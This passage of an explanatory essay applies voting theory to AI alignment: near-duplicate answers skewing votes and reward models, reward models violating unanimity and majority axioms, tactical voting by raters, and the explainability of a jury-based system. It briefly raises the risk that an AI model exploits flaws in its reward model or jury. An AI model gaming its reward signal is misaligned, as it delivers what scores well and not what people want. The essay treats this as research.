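A chatbot can easily write the same answer twice in slightly different words. Suppose five of nine jurors prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. Adding a near-copy of either answer can change the result, though it shouldn't.

If the chatbot adds a near-copy of A, A's supporters may split, with three putting A first and two putting the copy first. If it adds a slightly worse copy of B instead, all nine jurors rank that copy just below B. (In the first case, B's supporters rank A above its copy.)

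| Candidate answers | Plurality | Borda count | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins, 5 to 4 | A wins, 5 to 4 | A wins, 5 to 4 |
| A, a copy of A, and B | B wins with 4 votes; A has 3 and the copy 2 | A wins with 12 points; B has 8 and the copy 7 | A wins, 5 to 4, after the copy drops out |
| A, B, and a worse copy of B | A wins with 5 votes; B has 4 and the copy 0 | B wins with 13 points; A has 10 and the copy 4 | A wins, 5 to 4, after the copy drops out |

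A copy takes votes from its original under plurality but can help it under Borda, as option C helped B in the five-voter example. Only instant runoff picks A every time, and Freedman chose it for the jury because it resists near-duplicates.

Near-copies of an answer can distort a reward model's scores, as they can a Borda count. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of reader, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, it scored art highest, though the readers' tastes hadn't changed. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that two near-copies together count about as much as one answer. Adding copies then left the scores roughly the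 same. The readers were simulated, however, and the researchers don't claim to know how often copies distort real training data.

Instant runoff can eliminate a compromise that few people put first, even if most would prefer it to the winner. Something like this probably happened with the mixed jury, where the answer denying women the vote won under instant runoff, while gradual reform won under Copeland, which compares the answers two at a time. The Schulze method used in the Habermas Machine might have kept the compromise while still resisting copies, but Freedman's test didn't include it.

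### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Pareto optimality is the condition that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should too. A Borda count meets this condition, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward modelling can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth. One group of users likes both equally, while a smaller group wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about warmth. Suppose also that the scores that best fit everyone's choices rise with detail and ignore warmth. One answer has slightly less detail (−0.1) and more warmth (+0.3) than another. Both groups prefer it, the first because it gains more in warmth than it loses in detail, and the second because it has less detail. The model nevertheless gives it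 a lower score than the other answer.

This happens because one set of weights has to fit every comparison at once, so getting the large, frequent disagreements right can mean getting a small point of agreement wrong. Ge and colleagues show that standard reward modelling also fails a second condition, that the model follow the majority on every pair of answers whenever a weighted sum can do so. They designed a rule based on Copeland's that meets both conditions.

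Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that both failures can persist even when the reward model uses a more complicated formula, and that unanimity can still fail when it is a small neural network. They treat each principle in a constitution as a voter, so if unanimity fails, an answer could score higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. Under idealised conditions, spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways answers can differ restores unanimity for reward models that are weighted sums, but not agreement with the majority.

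In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) allow a small correction to each answer's score, which is enough to meet both conditions, but only for answers the developer has already collected votes on. For new answers, they propose a weighted sum trained to break the conditions less often. On one set of real preference data, it broke them 16% less often than the standard method.

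These proofs show that failures are possible but don't establish how often they happen. They still favour a jury like Freedman's over a pooled reward model, because jurors vote directly on the candidate answers and their preferences don't have to be combined into one formula. If every juror ranks one answer below another, the lower one can't get any first-choice votes while the other remains a candidate.

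### Voting tactically

People who know how a vote works may not vote honestly. Suppose five people rank three answers A, B, C and four rank them B, A, C. Under a Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second, A wins by 14 points to 13. If two of the four falsely rank A last, A drops to 12 points and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who compare answers for a reward model have the same incentive, because the model aggregates their choices in the same way. They could claim to prefer a bad answer to their favourite's main rival.

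Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem, because under any reasonable rule for choosing between three or more options, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Freedman's jurors, like the food charity's participants, couldn't know what their models would vote on later, but they could pretend to care only about purity.

Freedman also hopes that a varied jury would be harder for an AI model to exploit than a single reward model, because a flaw in one juror's model wouldn't affect the others. This is only partly convincing, because the jurors' models all use the same components with different weights. If one component wrongly gives high scores to long answers, every juror who gives it a positive weight will share the mistake.

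### What a juror could check

Freedman calls the system explainable, and the vote itself is, because anyone with access to the ballots could see how each juror's model ranked the answers and redo the count. A user who disliked an answer could find out what the other options were and how close the vote was.

It is much harder to explain why a juror's model ranked the answers as it did. In the test, a juror could learn that their model gave a lot of weight to authority and very little to care, and object. But Freedman picked those components by hand. A real system would learn them from data, and Freedman accepts that learned components have no built-in meaning. A juror might learn only that their model gives component four a weight of 0.8, which they could not recognise or dispute.

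Developers could show jurors pairs of answers that differ mainly on one component, or show each juror the rankings from their model and ask for corrections, as researchers have suggested for the Habermas Machine. The second option seems more useful, because people can judge a ranking without understanding the components. At the accuracy Freedman measured on simulated people, a typical ballot ranking ten answers would have four to six of its 45 pairs in the wrong order.

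Freedman describes the jury's membership, the candidate answers and the voting rule as transparent controls that an operator can adjust. These controls are useful but also worrying, because an operator who disliked the mixed jury's decision on women's rights could have reversed it by switching from instant runoff to Borda, without altering any ballots. Freedman warns that such choices could make unrepresentative results look democratically legitimate. An operator could reduce that risk by drawing jurors by lot and publishing the voting rule before anyone sees the candidate answers.
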